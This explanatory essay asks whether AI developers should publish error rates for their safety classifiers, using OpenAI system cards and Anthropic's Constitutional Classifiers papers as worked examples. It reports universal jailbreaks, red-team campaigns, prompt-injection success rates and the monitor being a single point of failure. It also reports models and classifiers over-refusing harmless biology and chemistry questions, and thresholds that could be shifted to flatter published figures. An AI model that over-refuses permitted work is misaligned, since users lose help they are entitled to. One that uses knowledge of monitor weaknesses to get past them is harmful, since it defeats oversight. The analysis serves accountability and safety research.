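# Should AI developers publish the error rates of their safety classifiers and filters?

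## What the error rates measure and who would use them

A safety classifier is an automated system that screens what people ask an AI model, or what the model answers, and flags material that looks harmful. Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), run these classifiers alongside their models. They also train the models themselves to decline certain requests, which is called refusal. Their strictest safeguards concern biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

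Safety classifiers and filters make two kinds of mistakes: they block some harmless requests, such as a nursing student's question about a toxin, and they let some harmful ones through. Developers test for both and publish part of what they find. For GPT-5.6, a model from the summer of 2026, OpenAI published the share of harmful material that its monitors caught in tests, but gave no figure alongside it for the harmless material they blocked. Whether developers should publish both rates depends on what users, researchers and attackers could learn from them, which depends on where in the system the rates come from.

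### How a request passes through the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that protection usually comes in several layers. OpenAI describes one such layered system in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

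The input check begins with a fast topical classifier, which scans the conversation and determines only whether it touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. It passes anything it flags to a slower model, the safety reasoner, which sorts the material into a taxonomy of threats and blocks what counts as high risk. The work is divided this way because reasoning models of this type take too much time and computing power to run on everything, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a report on two openly released classifiers. A false alarm from the topical classifier therefore causes the user a short delay, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also notes about a similar two-stage design. A miss by the topical classifier is more serious, because the safety reasoner never sees the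 material.

The main model then reads the request and may refuse it. It can err by refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or by complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safeguards.

If the model starts to answer, the output check runs. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which read patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. When the patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate check. The answer then either resumes or stops for good. If it stops, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown, according to OpenAI's help pages. Anthropic handles many blocked requests differently. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback in which a less capable model answers when the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 fires. With a fallback,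 a user whose request is flagged by mistake gets a weaker answer instead of none.

In the last layer, OpenAI escalates accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to human review, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. Errors at this stage affect a person or company and can last. An error rate that counts single requests does not measure these effects. After many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything an account sends, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their end users, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier once it is blocked, according to its developer documentation.

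The error rate of one layer is not enough to calculate the error rate of the whole stack. Suppose the main model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate classifier catches 80%. If their mistakes are independent, 10% × 20% = 2% of harmful requests get past both. If the classifier misses every harmful request that the model misses, 10% get through. False alarms also add up. If the model refuses 1% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks another 0.5%, users lose 1.5% of their harmless requests. When a topical classifier is followed by a safety reasoner, both must flag a request before the system acts on it, so adding the second layer reduces false alarms but increases misses.

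OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers to keep their mistakes from coinciding. The GPT-5.6 figures offer limited evidence of how much two checks overlap. In biology, OpenAI's monitors caught 87.7% of harmful material when judged on prompts, 89.7% when judged on the model's output and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks fired, unrelated mistakes would have produced overall rates of about 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cybersecurity. On that reading, the two cybersecurity checks mostly missed the same cases, and together they caught little more than the output check alone.

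### The measures, worked through one example

Every measure of a filter's accuracy comes from a two-by-two table that counts requests by whether they were harmful and whether the filter blocked them. For example, a filter might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and block 0.5% of the harmless requests while missing 5% of the harmful ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
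|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

The next table defines the measures and gives their values for this example and for the same filter on traffic with 10,000 harmful requests per million.

| Measure | Definition | 100 harmful | 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful requests ÷ all requests | 0.01% | 1% |
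| False-positive rate | harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | harmful requests blocked ÷ all requests blocked | about 2% | about 66% |
| Trigger rate | all requests blocked ÷ all requests | 0.51% | 1.4% |

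Nothing about the filter differs between the two columns of figures. Its precision climbs from about 2% to about 66% because it now catches 9,500 harmful requests, while the number of harmless ones it blocks stays near 5,000. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the relation is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, the term with *f* dominates the denominator, so false positives outnumber true catches even when the false-positive rate is low. The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins, because the rate an operator needs may be too low to achieve.

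The same relation makes precision on a test set misleading. Testers often use a set that is half harmful and half harmless, on which the filter above would have a precision of 99.5%. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), therefore recalculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Real base rates can be lower. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports OpenAI's estimate that between 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users have sensitive mental-health conversations. If 0.15% of requests were harmful, the filter's precision would be about 22%.

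Recall and the false-positive rate depend on a threshold that the developer chooses, though not on the base rate. *If you're presenting a classifier that detects misalignment* explains that a classifier usually produces a score, which the operator compares with the threshold to make a decision. Lowering the threshold blocks more requests, both harmful and harmless. Suppose that lowering it raises the example filter's recall from 95% to 99% and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. The filter then blocks four more harmful requests and about 15,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls the extra zone a safety margin. If a developer published only the 99% recall, the change would look like progress to readers.

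SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, measured both kinds of error in a test of two systems. The safeguarded version of Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused (its miss rate), compared with 33.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests (its false-positive rate), compared with 1% for Sol. Which system is better depends on both rates, on how much harm a miss and a wrong refusal each do, and on how rare harmful requests are.

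Summary scores that combine both kinds of error into one number are also hard to interpret. In its report on the open classifiers, OpenAI gives the larger one 46.3% on an internal test and 82.9% on a public data set. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The internal test measures accuracy and counts an answer as correct only if the classifier gets every one of several policies right. The public one uses the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that doesn't show which of them is weak.

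An average over all users can hide a high error rate for one group. If biology makes up 1% of harmless traffic, and a filter blocks 45% of harmless biology requests and 0.05% of other harmless requests, its overall false-positive rate is about 0.5%. A biologist would find the service close to useless, even though most users would never notice the filter.

The trigger rate is the easiest figure to produce, since the operator only has to count how often the filter fires, but it is not an error rate. In the first example, the trigger rate would be 0.51% if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests and 0.50% if it caught none. When harm is this rare, the trigger rate is a useful approximation of the false-positive rate but carries almost no information about misses. Changes in the trigger rate are also ambiguous. Anthropic reported that an update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its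 testing. A drop like that can come from fewer mistakes on harmless requests, more misses, or both.

### Why misses are harder to count

A developer can estimate false positives by reviewing the requests its filter blocked. In the first example, the filter blocked about 5,095 requests. Reviewers who read 500 of them would find around nine harmful requests and about 490 mistakes, which is enough for a fair estimate. Users also help, since people tend to complain when an innocent question gets no answer.

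Nobody complains when a filter misses a harmful request. In the example, the five missed requests are among about 994,900 that the filter let through, or one in about 199,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 95% chance of finding none. If the filter had missed half of the harmful requests instead of 5%, the reviewer would still have about a 60% chance of finding none. A reviewer can therefore hardly tell a good filter from a poor one with a random check of this size.

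Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute compares the violations that content moderation misses with the "dark figure" in criminology, the crimes that are never reported to the police and so are missing from the statistics. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, an essay on reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act, Davy argues that companies are much better placed than criminologists because they can observe everything on their platforms, draw a sample and have people judge it. Sampling works well for nudity or spam, which are common. For a request about weapons that turns up once in ten thousand messages or less, the developer needs an enormous sample. The developer can instead search where harm is likely, but the result no longer represents all traffic.

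Developers mostly build test sets instead. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it supplements measurements of real use with deliberately difficult test cases because the relevant mental-health conversations are so rare. The test set used for the GPT-5.6 monitor figures combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The monitor's recall of 80.6% was measured on that mixture, so it doesn't show whether recall would be higher or lower on what attackers actually send.

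Attackers also change what they send. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards in several rounds. In every round, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are techniques that work across a whole class of harmful requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Recall on a fixed set of prompts is a poor guide to how often a classifier would catch someone using such a technique, and a miss rate measured in June may be too high or too low by July.

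An error rate also depends on what is counted. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that a user can assemble a harmful project from individually permissible steps spread over sessions, accounts and products. In an account of its work on context, it acknowledges that signs of danger in conversations about self-harm can be just as scattered. If a filter misses an attack made up of forty innocuous requests, the attack counts as one miss when errors are counted by account but as none when they are counted by request.

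Finally, error rates depend on someone's judgment of which requests were harmful, and these labels (the ground truth) are open to dispute. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic notes that makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. It adds that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like this sort of research. Experts do not always agree even when they can see the whole conversation. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that specialists who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were rating answers, not requests about biology, but if the labels used to score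 a classifier are that unreliable, some of its measured errors will be disagreements between raters.

Published false-positive rates also depend on how the developer labels content. Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside the scope of what the company intends to block, and that scope includes dual-use research in virology or toxicology. If a vaccine researcher's legitimate work triggers a fallback, it counts as a correct detection under this definition, though the researcher would presumably call it an error. A developer could change its false-positive rate by narrowing or widening the scope, even if the classifier's decisions stayed the same.

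### Arguments for and against, and the possible readers

Published error rates would help people choose between models. According to a Tech Policy Press article on child safety, researchers including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru proposed in 2019 that models come with short documents on their strengths and limits, partly so that consumers could compare products and businesses could decide which model to build on. Error rates belong in such a document. A hospital choosing a model would want the false-positive rate for medical questions, and a company running a service for teenagers would probably care more about how often harmful content gets through.

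Published error rates also allow scientific checking, because outsiders can try to reproduce or refute a rate when the developer describes the test set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that the public deserves to know what a developer does to reduce the risks it imposes, and that independent experts should scrutinise those measures.

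Davy adds another use, which is holding the operator accountable for both kinds of mistake. Recall bears on people's right to a safe service, and precision on how far the operator curtails their freedom of expression. Someone who sees both rates can judge how the operator weighs one against the other. In Davy's view, counts of removals and appeals do not allow this because they don't show whether the decisions were right.

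The first argument against publication is that it could help attackers. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report, with details unsuitable for disclosure left out, such as information attackers might use. An attacker might use a low recall figure for a named field to decide where to try. A related dispute arose when OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers for anyone to download. Fortune (2025) described the risk that this could show attackers how the safeguards work, but noted that openness could also help researchers strengthen them. That release included the classifiers' full internal settings, which is much more information than an error rate.

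Critics can also point out that readers may draw unsound comparisons from the figures. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and data sets change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the newest ones. It is even harder to compare two companies that define harm differently, and a developer that builds a harder test will look worse.

The remaining objection is that publishing error rates gives companies an incentive to manipulate them. If only the false-positive rate is public, a company under pressure to reduce it can do so within a day by raising the classifier's threshold, without disclosing the resulting increase in misses. If only recall is public, the company can lower the threshold instead and leave the extra false positives unreported. Publishing both rates prevents this, but companies could still improve their figures in other ways, such as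 by choosing easier test cases.

Developers could also give different readers different amounts of information instead of publishing everything to everyone. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers report safety-critical information to actors in government, industry and civil society. Information released to the general public reaches ordinary users, businesses that buy access, journalists and, unavoidably, attackers. Vetted researchers would get data under conditions, which is one of the routes Davy suggests for social media platforms. Auditors and hired testers can see more under contract. Four private firms that red-teamed GPT-5.6 (made authorised attempts to break it) could watch the classifier's labels in real time and read the safety reasoner's chain of thought.

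Governments already receive some of this information. The UK AI Security Institute could see as much of the GPT-5.6 safeguards as the private firms could, and OpenAI also gave it the exact wording of the policies. In the United States, researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested two versions of the Fable 5 safeguards in June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release.

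## OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent: a developer prints recall and precision

A year before the GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI published both recall and precision for a safety monitor on ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI explains that it treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which means the model could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and it activated the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had not classified any earlier release this way.

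### The monitor and how OpenAI tested it

The monitor had the same two stages as the later systems described above. The first was a topical classifier that looked only for biology, and the second was a reasoning monitor that did the same job as the later safety reasoner. The monitor covered all of the agent's traffic, including user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

The reasoning monitor's taxonomy had three main categories. Biological weaponization covers help unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as ways to evade DNA order screening. High-risk dual-use biology covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that vaccine and drug research can fall into this category. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general scientific explanations. The monitor had to separate the first two categories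 from all other biology.

| Stage | What it had to pick out | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | biology, among all conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| Reasoning monitor | weaponization or high-risk dual-use content, among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

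The reasoning monitor has a precision of 0.647 and a recall of 0.838, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.647 × 0.838 / 1.485, or 0.730. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average is. If 1% of a test set were harmful, a filter that blocked everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. Its F1 would be about 0.02, while the ordinary average would be about 0.5. F1 treats the two measures as equally important, so a monitor with a recall of 0.647 and a precision of 0.838 would also score 0.730, although it would miss more than twice as much harmful material. OpenAI says in a note to the table that it optimised for high recall and accepted lower precision, and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses by accident.

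The table also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages. OpenAI does not define the term, but it probably refers to how dependably the monitors run rather than to their accuracy.

OpenAI tested the two stages on very different material. For the topical classifier, it used prompts and answers that represent production traffic, with synthetic labels marking each item as biology or not. Synthetic labels usually come from another model, so some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the labels. OpenAI then chose a threshold that kept recall at 0.95 or higher. The recall of 0.960 therefore mostly results from that choice, which also lowered precision to 0.737.

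OpenAI built a deliberately hard set of examples for the reasoning monitor, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and calibrated their judgments against one another. These labels are probably more reliable than the synthetic ones, but the mix of cases does not resemble ordinary use.

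OpenAI does not give the number of examples in either set. A recall of 0.838 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 100 harmful examples, and about two points with 1,000. OpenAI does publish confidence intervals for the model's capability tests in the same card.

### What a reader can and cannot work out

For every 1,000 biology items, the topical classifier catches 960 and misses 40. At a precision of 0.737, it also flags about 343 items unrelated to biology. The test set resembles real traffic, so these proportions should roughly hold in use, and about a quarter of the items the reasoning monitor checks will not be about biology.

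The false-positive rate takes one more number, the share of biology in all traffic, which OpenAI does not publish. With *r* for recall, *p* for precision and *b* for that share, the false-positive rate is:

*f* = *rb*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *b*))

| Assumed share of biology in traffic | False-positive rate of the topical classifier | Share of all traffic sent to the reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
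| 1% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 13% |

If 5% of traffic is biology, the classifier wrongly flags about 1.8% of the remaining traffic. The reasoning monitor then reviews these items, and most of them presumably pass after a short delay. A user might mistake the 1.8% for the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

The table does not give enough information to calculate how often the reasoning monitor blocks harmless material, which users would want to know. For every 1,000 harmful examples in its test set, the monitor caught 838 and raised about 457 false alarms. Those false alarms would be 46% of the harmless examples if half the set was harmful, but about 5% if only a tenth was. Even the correct figure would describe borderline cases that OpenAI picked for their difficulty, and the rate for a student's homework question could be far lower.

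The precision of 0.647 has the same limitation, so it does not mean that 35% of the monitor's blocks in real use were mistakes. Suppose that 65,000 items out of a million reach the monitor and 100 of them are harmful. At its measured recall, the monitor catches about 84. Its precision is then 56% if it wrongly blocks 0.1% of the remaining items (about 65 false alarms), and 11% if it wrongly blocks 1% (about 650).

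A reader who wants the recall of the whole monitor might multiply the two published values. The result, 0.960 × 0.838, is about 0.80, which would mean that one harmful item in five gets through both stages. This is not the system's real recall, for several reasons:

- The 0.960 refers to biology of every kind. The classifier might recognise a detailed request about a pathogen more easily than a passing mention of cells, or it might miss dangerous requests more often because attackers disguise them.
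- The 0.838 comes from a set that OpenAI filled with difficult cases, including ones chosen because an earlier monitor had failed on them. Recall on plainly worded harmful requests is probably higher.
- The system checks a conversation at several points, so a harmful exchange that passes as a user message may still be caught in the answer.

The main model's own refusals also limit the damage. In OpenAI's tests without the monitor, the model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of a filtered sample of adversarial prompts resembling real traffic. So even without the monitor, at most 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts could have produced a harmful answer. How far the monitor lowered that figure depends on whether it caught the cases the model handled badly, which cannot be determined from the published numbers.

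Recall is even harder to interpret when an attacker is persistent. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone trying to cause severe harm would have to question the model over weeks or months. If a monitor with a recall of 0.80 missed harmful exchanges at random, the chance of five in a row getting through would be about 0.03%. But the monitor could have the same average recall and still miss all five from an attacker whose jailbreak works every time. OpenAI made universal jailbreaks the main focus of its work on these safeguards.

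### What OpenAI withheld and what testers found

As in the GPT-5.6 card, the public account of the safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details such as "information potentially useful to attackers". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal report when it found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Outsiders therefore saw only part of the evidence behind the release, and they cannot tell whether the internal report contains more error rates, such as separate recall for weaponization or precision on real traffic.

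In the same 2025 card, OpenAI printed the overall recall and precision of both stages but withheld information that might help attackers. It also published how often the model, in tests, resisted prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other content that the agent reads. In one category, the rate was only 67%. OpenAI withheld the specific attacks to avoid giving future attackers "a roadmap".

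The sharpest outside criticism in the card comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of defence but not all. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. If the safeguards depend so heavily on the monitor, its miss rate on new attacks matters more than its recall on a fixed set, but the card does not include that miss rate.

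OpenAI also hired 16 experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind them before launch or decided on review that the content was allowed. The UK AI Security Institute also found universal attacks, which OpenAI patched. Because OpenAI fixed what the testers found, their results are weak evidence of how hard it would have been to find the next weakness. OpenAI also bans accounts, but this defence depends on stopping banned users from opening new ones. The company says it has measures against this but gives no figure for how well they work.

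The card has little evidence about how often the model refuses harmless biology questions. The red teamers' 69 flagged submissions included 25 cases in which the model seemed unnecessarily cautious. These cases do not yield an over-refusal rate, because the red teamers were looking for dangerous answers and nobody counted how many harmless questions they asked. OpenAI wrote that its policy was conservative where experts disagree about what to restrict, and that over-refusal was more likely than a leak in those areas.

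### How the figures changed in later system cards

OpenAI has not routinely included the 2025 table in its system cards. It reprinted the table once, published cards without monitor error rates in spring 2026, and published recall again that summer.

| System card | Biology monitor | Cybersecurity monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | recall and precision for each stage | not applicable |
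| GPT-5, August 2025 | the same figures, reprinted | not applicable |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | no figures; refers to the GPT-5 card | no recall or precision |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | no recall or precision | no recall or precision |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | recall only (94.8% overall) | recall only (80.6% overall) |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | refers to the July card | refers to the July card |

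Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated all the figures. OpenAI explained that it was using the same monitor models and had not retested them. But GPT-5 was the first model with this classification that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that other companies use to build products. If biology questions were more or less common among those companies' users than in the original test traffic, the topical classifier's precision would have been different.

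The GPT-5 card also includes a second test of the same monitor. Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, made 28,367 attempts to extract bioweapons information and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI concluded that the other two were grading errors. By that count, the monitor caught all 58 genuine cases, although it had missed 16% of the harmful examples in the hard set. A company that published only the Gray Swan result would appear to have a much better monitor. The 58 cases also provide less evidence than 58 unrelated attacks would, because they came from only six types of jailbreak.

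In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and described its safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for biology. Readers who follow that reference find test results from July 2025 but aren't told whether they still applied.

GPT-5.4 was also the first general-purpose model to which OpenAI applied its stricter cybersecurity safeguards. The card describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor but gives neither recall nor precision for it. It does report that the main model avoided unsafe responses in cybersecurity tests 97.8% of the time on a set drawn from real traffic and 98.7% of the time on synthetic data. OpenAI again called its description a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report and gave the same reason for withholding the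 rest.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI described results against known attacks instead of error rates. Expert red teamers could get the main model to produce harmful biological content, but the safety reasoner identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from the biology and cybersecurity campaigns. This does not show that recall is 100%, because OpenAI does not say how many jailbreaks there were, and it had used the campaigns to improve the safeguards, which makes those attacks easier to block than new ones. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final cybersecurity safeguards because of a configuration problem.

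OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) again included monitor figures. OpenAI now reported recall for the whole two-stage system, so readers no longer had to estimate it by multiplying the recall of each stage. It also published recall for cybersecurity, which the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 cards lack. It gave no precision for either domain and did not explain why.

The 94.8% for biology does not show that the monitor improved on the 0.80 from multiplying the 2025 figures, because the test set changed and the 2025 product was not a measured recall. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 reasoning monitor performs comparably to the one for GPT-5.5, but it had published no recall for GPT-5.5 to compare against. It also gives a single set of figures for three models with different safeguards. Sol and Terra, the two more capable versions, have activation classifiers, while Luna, the smallest, does not.

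Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports an early recall of 93.5% on a different biology test. It developed four scenarios involving novel biological threats and built six tasks to stand in for them. OpenAI keeps the scenarios secret because they could be hazardous, and only selected outside experts have seen them. It still published the recall, so it evidently considered the error rate safe to release even though it withheld the scenarios.

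The card gives only indirect evidence about false alarms in cybersecurity. OpenAI states that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and warns that this can cause friction for harmless users. The card does not break the increase down by cause. Better recall alone could explain it only if the earlier safeguards caught a tenth or less of the harmful activity. Otherwise, some of the increase must come from more harmful traffic, a broader definition of what to block, or more false positives.

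OpenAI published an over-refusal test in biology, but it covers the main model without the monitors. Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of the benign prompts, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's own system card, published in March, did not include its figure. The prompts may be unusually difficult, so the rate in everyday use was probably lower, but a biologist choosing a model that spring would still have wanted to know the result.

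When OpenAI updated Sol in August 2026, it reported that the new version responded safely to 94.5% of dual-use biology prompts, up from 91.1% for the July version. It left out the row for benign prompts that the July card had included, and gave no reason. Without an over-refusal rate, readers cannot tell whether the model had become better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones or simply more cautious. OpenAI referred readers to the July card for the monitors.

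In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework (OpenAI, 2026). In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But SecureBio's biology test found that Astra with safeguards refused more harmless requests than Sol. Both results can be true because OpenAI's statement is based on difficult requests from real use and red teaming, across many subjects. Still, a biologist who relied on OpenAI's statement would expect Astra to refuse fewer harmless requests than Sol, the opposite of what SecureBio measured.

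## Anthropic's classifier papers and the refusal tables in system cards

Anthropic has published two research papers that report how much ordinary traffic its classifiers block and the results of long attempts to break them. OpenAI's tables of recall and precision do not include how much ordinary traffic its monitors block. Anthropic's system cards report tests of how often the main model, rather than the classifiers, refuses harmful and harmless requests.

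### The 2025 paper and its three systems

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trains from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The rules allow some subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbid others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for the rules, and the classifiers learn from those examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

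The paper covers three versions of the system, which refused very different amounts of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

| Version | Forbidden subject | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | Test against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% refused | more than 3,000 hours of human red teaming |
| Improved version | the same | about 1.74% refused | a sample of prompts from the prototype's red teaming |
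| Chemical-weapons version | chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | automated jailbreaks |

Only the prototype went through the large red-teaming programme. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found one. But the prototype refused 44% of traffic, which is too much for a public product, and its resistance to attack is only weak evidence about the versions that refused far less. Sharma and colleagues caution that the red teamers never targeted the improved version.

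The headline figures are for the chemical-weapons version of the classifiers. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so about 5% of the jailbreaks that worked on the model alone also got past the classifiers (4.4 ÷ 86). The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

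The 4.4% is a miss rate on a narrow test. The prompts were disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers had removed any that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They counted an answer as harmful only if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answers, and a different cut-off would have given a different rate. In a related check of 10,000 answers, 117 had already revealed harmful information by the time the output classifier stopped them, and a simple count of blocked answers would include those 117 as successes.

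### Whether 0.38% was an increase or a total

Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and found that the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) restated the result in *Constitutional Classifiers++* as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic", which reads as the total refusal rate. The increase is the right figure for judging the classifiers alone, but a user who wants to know how often Claude refuses requests needs the total, which is higher because it includes the model's own refusals.

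In a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The classifiers could still have increased refusals, because a classifier can add refusals but cannot undo the model's own. The sample was too small for a precise estimate. If the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that the model would have answered, the rate for all traffic was probably between 0.2% and 0.6%.

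### The same classifiers on four kinds of material

The chemical-weapons classifiers were much harder on chemistry than the average suggests.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused |
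| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The classifiers blocked about one in 67 of the easier exam questions and one in four of the harder ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that sorting complex technical content takes more knowledge of chemistry than the classifiers have. Among classifiers that caught the same share of jailbreaks, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes. The WildChat figure is less reliable than the exam figures because the researchers treat those conversations as harmless, but the filter they describe selected only for chemistry. A few of the blocks may therefore have been correct.

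The choice of thresholds may also have contributed. The researchers looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under set limits. They set limits for general conversations and an over-refusal benchmark, but no separate limit for chemistry, so the average false positive rate can stay low while the classifiers block a large share of chemists' questions.

A developer could truthfully publish either 1.5% or 26% from this table as its only false-positive rate. A chemist would learn very little from the 0.38% rate, and the 26% rate would alarm people who never ask about chemistry. A useful disclosure would therefore give an average for all users and separate rates for the fields closest to the forbidden subject, and describe each test set.

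### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the system after further testing revealed attacks that the older design missed, partly because it assessed prompts and answers separately. The new design assesses them together. Like OpenAI's monitors, it has two stages, a probe that uses little compute and a classifier that uses more.

The probe screens all traffic. It is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates

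*z* = *w* · *a* + *c*

where *a* is the list of activation values at that point and *w* and *c* are numbers learned in training. The system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that a single stray spike does not stop a harmless answer.

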